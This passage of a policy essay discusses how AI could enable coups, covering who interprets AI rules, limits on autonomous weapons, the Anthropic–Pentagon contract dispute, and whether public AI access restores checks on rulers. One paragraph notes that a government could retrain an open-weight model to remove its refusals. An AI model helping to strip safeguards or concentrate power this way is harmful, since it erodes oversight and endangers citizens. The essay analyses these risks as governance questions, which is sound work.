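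Somebody also has to decide what the rules mean in a disputed case. Forethought considers several options and finds a danger in each. An AI that follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules gives those people too much power. If it always defers to a committee or court, the committee could stage the coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, it may accept a loophole that nobody foresaw. Forethought's most confident advice is to find as many difficult cases as possible in advance and test models on them. This should make absurd mistakes rarer, but it won't settle whom an AI should obey when two candidates both claim to have won an election and each has a judge's ruling in their favor.

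Developers currently write most of these rules, so AI refusal restrains a state better than it restrains a developer. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse Anthropic, but it also trains Claude and could train it differently. Its constitution covers general-purpose Claude models but not some specialised ones, so a model built for the military might have other rules. The Pentagon worries that a company could put its own moral views into military AI. That is a reasonable objection to letting developers write the rules, and Congress could address it by writing them itself. Under American military law, soldiers are already expected to disobey clearly illegal orders, and Congress could require the same of military AI.

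### Could a leader remove the rules?

Forethought also proposes limits that don't depend on an AI's judgement. No one person should be able to direct enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Junior officers could each control a small group of weapons, so that a general would need human subordinates to use a large force. Alternatively, any order to a large group could require approval from several people, perhaps with a court able to veto it. Forethought suggests more tentatively that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down an uprising. Those soldiers could still refuse, and Madison's argument depends most on human refusal in that situation.

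The Autonomous Warfare Command seems to concentrate control instead, since it would bring drone programmes now spread across the armed services under one four-star headquarters. There are good military reasons for this, and a combatant commander still works through many subordinates. But Congress has a good opportunity to add limits of this type while it considers the legislation the Pentagon wants.

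A leader planning to seize power would try to remove such limits first. Forethought admits this but gives reasons to think some would survive. A government can't change a supplier's terms on its own, and other powerful people would resist changes that weakened them. Many leaders may also be opportunists who would attempt a coup only if an easy chance came up.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested the argument about suppliers' terms ten months after Forethought made it. As Forethought had expected, Hegseth couldn't rewrite Anthropic's contract. But he could drop Anthropic and buy from its competitors. One supplier's terms restrain a government only if the alternatives are much worse or their makers insist on the same terms.

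The argument about opportunists is stronger. A president who had to repeal a law before commanding a robot army would need votes in Congress, and the attempt would warn everyone else. A president who ignored the law would need many officers to go along. The chief executive of an AI company faces fewer obstacles, because a small team could change a model's training without a public vote. A law requiring outside auditors to check the training would make that harder.

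### Does public access make rulers need people again?

Public access to AI mostly doesn't restore the check that people lose when a ruler needs fewer of them. A union with an excellent AI model can organise a strike more easily, but the strike works only if somebody needs the strikers. If AI can do their jobs, giving the union AI as well doesn't make the employer or the government need its members.

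Public access to AI might delay the point at which governments stop depending on their people. Drago and Laine want to keep human labour at the centre of the economy, and AI that helps people do better work serves that aim more than AI that replaces them. As long as a nurse or mechanic with an AI model is more useful than the model alone, governments will keep needing their work and their taxes. But employers who would rather do without the nurse or mechanic can use the same models, so wide access could also speed up replacement.

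Once AI could do nearly all the work, people might still have influence as owners. If millions of citizens owned the chips and power plants that produced the country's income, a government would need what they owned. However, property is a weaker protection than labour, because a government can seize a data centre and keep it running, but it can't get engineering done by arresting a striking engineer.

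Open weights also make it easier to get around an AI's refusal. If Claude refuses to help a government track its opponents, the government can download an open-weight model, retrain it to obey, and run it on far more compute than the opponents have. That model might be several months behind the frontier, but so would the one the opponents downloaded. Keeping all capable models on developers' servers would prevent this, but it would also let a few companies decide what everyone else, including an elected government, may do with AI.

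Public access to AI is more useful when a build-up leaves records. Reporters could use AI to search military contracts, planning applications and electricity deals for signs of an unannounced robot factory. They would be much less likely to discover what a model was doing inside a company's own data centre. Even if they did, they would need judges, soldiers or voters whom the ruler could not yet ignore. The public therefore has the most to gain from using AI early, to win disclosure laws and limits on military AI while governments still depend on people to fight, work and pay taxes.
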